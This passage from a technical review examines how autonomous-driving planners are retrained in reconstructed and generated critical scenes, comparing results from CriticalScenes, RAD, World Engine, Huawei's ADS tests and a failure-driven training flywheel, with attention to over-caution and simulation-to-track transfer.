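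One could test for this by running the trained planner on rendered scenes without a threat, or by including such scenes in the training data. Theocharous and colleagues report doing neither. They do show that the planner's detection of the perturbed actor rose only from 93.5% to 96.7%, so better detection can't explain most of the improvement.

Both sets of scenes also come from nuScenes, with the same cameras and recording style. The researchers don't state whether the 39 streets used for training include any of NeuroNCAP's 14 sequences. The training encounters in CriticalScenes are also much like NeuroNCAP's, with crossing and head-on threats, some of them stationary. The result shows that SparseDrive can apply what it learned to a new renderer, but it provides little evidence about cut-ins, which neither set contains.

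### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in the simulator and receives a score for the result, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. Nobody has to provide the correct path, which suits perturbed scenes because it is much easier to recognise a crash than to specify the ideal way to avoid it.

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to an end-to-end planner in scenes made with Gaussian splatting. The planner encounters unfamiliar situations through trial and error, while an added imitation term keeps its driving close to a human's. Its collision rate was about a third that of planners trained by imitation alone. The test scenes were new to the planner but were also made with Gaussian splatting, so the comparison lacks the check across renderers that CriticalScenes provides.

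*World Engine* (2026) describes a method that concentrates the practice on situations where the planner is weak. It has four stages:

1. Train a planner by imitation, run it on real logs and flag the scenes in which its path hits something or leaves the road.
2. Rebuild those scenes with Gaussian splatting.
3. Vary the traffic with a diffusion model, for example by giving another car a new destination that makes it cut in.
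4. Let the planner drive in the results and train it with rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time-to-collision, making progress and driving smoothly.

The last stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) - \lambda\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward for a drive $\tau$. The KL term measures how much the choices of the new planner $\pi_\phi$ differ from those of the original planner $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ when both receive the same images $o_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, training on emergencies might make the planner worse at normal driving.

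While AdvSim searches for the worst possible variation, this method trains on many variations of events that had already caused trouble. This reduces the risk of training on a single simulator error, but the method can't find dangers that have no counterpart in the logs.

The researchers found 5,340 such scenes for training in nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs. They tested the planner in closed loop on 288 failure-prone scenes from separate logs. A four-second run counted as a success if the ego vehicle stayed on the road without hitting anything. Progress and the overall driving score are out of 100.

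| Training after imitation | Success | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary logs | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Failure-prone logs | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Simulated replays of rare events | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Closed-loop drives, traffic model off | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Closed-loop drives, traffic model on | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method reduced failures from about 76 to 32. Training on the original logs of the same kinds of event barely improved closed-loop performance, so the gain depended on the simulated scenes. This is stronger evidence for simulation than AdvSim's result, where most of the gain came from hard real scenes.

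Training on simulated replays raised the success rate nearly as much, but the planner then made almost a third less progress. Turning on the traffic model in closed-loop drives raised success by 10.9 points but lowered progress by 9, so some of the extra safety probably came from driving more slowly. The full method still made slightly more progress than the original planner.

The researchers estimate that matching their closed-loop gain by imitation alone would take 10 to 14 times as much driving data. They reached that figure by extrapolating a trend well beyond the largest dataset they tested. They trained and tested the planner in the same simulator, and acknowledge that images far from the recorded path contain artifacts that may affect what the planner learns.

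### Huawei's simulated and real tests

*World Engine* also covers Huawei's ADS, a production system that runs on more than a million vehicles. The researchers started with a planner trained on about 80,000 hours of driving, then trained it further on a mix of one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones.

Cut-in collisions fell by 45.5% in simulation. The driving software ran on the vehicle's own computer, but the simulator supplied the sensor data.

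| Simulated test | Cases | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cut-ins: collisions | 643 | −45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins: low time-to-collision | 643 | −13.4% |
| Rare interactions: collisions at junctions | 1,206 | −24.1% |
| Rare interactions: collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 1,206 | −15.8% |
| Ordinary driving: collisions with moving objects | 10,986 | −13.2% |
| Ordinary driving: collisions with static objects | 10,986 | −20.0% |

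All six measures improved, including those for ordinary driving, but the other five changed by much less than 45.5%.

The real-world test covered about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The original planner needed one intervention, when it tried to accelerate as another car merged in front of it, and the retrained planner needed none. *World Engine* presents this as evidence that the improvement carries over to the road, but one intervention is far too few to show that. If the retrained planner still needed an intervention every 200 kilometres on average, it would have a 37% chance of completing this test without one.

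A developer would ideally repeat the whole process, because a retrained planner fails in different scenes from the old one. On nuPlan, however, several rounds of training tended to destabilise the planner. The researchers suspect that their 58-million-parameter network was too small to absorb repeated corrections.

### When fewer collisions mean too much caution

The easiest way to avoid a collision is to drive slowly or not at all, and NeuroNCAP doesn't penalise needless braking. SparseDrive's results on ordinary nuScenes recordings give some cause for concern, because after the CriticalScenes training its plans ended 1.62 metres from the human path after three seconds, up from 0.95 metres. Theocharous and colleagues don't report how much of the increase came from slower driving.

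In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured caution directly. They worked mainly with AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, two driving models built on networks trained on images and text. In reconstructed nuScenes scenes, they inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. Each scene has a control with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

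A rule-based expert supplies the correct behaviour. It slows to 4 m/s before reaching the parked vehicle in both versions. If a pedestrian appears, it waits half a second, as a human driver might, and then brakes to stop a metre short. For a pedestrian who appears with a time-to-collision of $d$ seconds, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{4^2}{2\,(4d - 2 - 1)} = \frac{8}{4d-3}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

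The 2 in the brackets is the distance in metres that the car covers during the delay, and the 1 is the safety gap. The scenes range from $d = 2.0$, which requires gentle braking at 1.6 m/s², to $d = 1.1$, which requires 5.7 m/s². Because the expert responds only after the pedestrian becomes visible, it doesn't teach the planner to react to a pedestrian it can't yet see, as a reused human path can.

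After each round of training, the program measures how often the model fails at each level of difficulty and generates more scenes at the levels where the model fails most. After this training, 75.1% of ReCogDrive's plans in the critical moments were collision-free, compared with 69.1% when the program spread the scenes evenly across the levels.

The controls were essential. Without them in the training data, the model learned to brake for parked vehicles in general. The collision-free share rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 67% of the expert's to 22%.

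Training on faulty scenes had a similar effect. Luo and colleagues normally discard a scene if the pedestrian appears at the wrong time or a detector can't recognise them as a person. Without these checks, the collision-free share rose to 80.4%, but the model made less progress and responded less often to the pedestrian's appearance. A planner that can't tell from the images when danger is coming may learn to slow down everywhere. Rendering errors in training data can therefore produce excessive caution as well as the artifact-based steering that Goff and colleagues found.

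Training only on generated scenes raised ReCogDrive's error on real recordings by 41%. Mixing in real recordings, so that they made up 80% of the training data, limited the increase to 5%.

### From the simulator to a test track

Luo and colleagues trained the models first on images from the expert's own drives and then in closed loop, where the model drives and the expert works out the correct plan from wherever the vehicle ends up. The table shows the results in 163 simulated pairs of scenes. A safe passage means the vehicle got past the pedestrian's path without a collision or another serious error.

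| Model and training | Pedestrian collisions | Safe passages | Progress in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 35.6% | 59.5% | 94.8% |
| AutoVLA, open-loop | 74.9% | 22.7% | 97.8% |
| AutoVLA, closed-loop | 12.3% | 78.5% | 91.5% |
| ReCogDrive, original | 43.6% | 15.3% | 74.7% |
| ReCogDrive, open-loop | 9.8% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| ReCogDrive, closed-loop | 4.9% | 85.9% | 95.4% |

Open-loop training more than doubled AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans in the open-loop test, but it more than doubled the model's collisions when it drove. This result, like UniAD's, is a strong reason not to judge such training by open-loop scores.

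The researchers then put ReCogDrive in a full-size van, where it controlled the speed. In an empty car park, they pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The original model passed safely in 1 run in 5, the open-loop version in 4 in 5 and the closed-loop version in 2 in 5. The other runs ended when the safety driver braked.

This is the closest published work to the missing experiment described earlier, although the researchers staged the same type of encounter rather than recreating a particular simulated failure on its original street. The original model did badly both in simulation and on the track. The open-loop version also did better than the original on the track, where it was travelling at 2.9 m/s rather than 4.0 m/s when the dummy came into view. With only five runs each, though, an improvement at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the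 training had made no difference.

The version that did best in simulation did worse on the track than the open-loop version. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training improved only the first point of each plan, since the simulator carried out only that point before the next plan replaced it. The van's computer may have made this worse. It took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan whose first point lay 0.5 seconds ahead, so that point was already out of date when the plan was ready.
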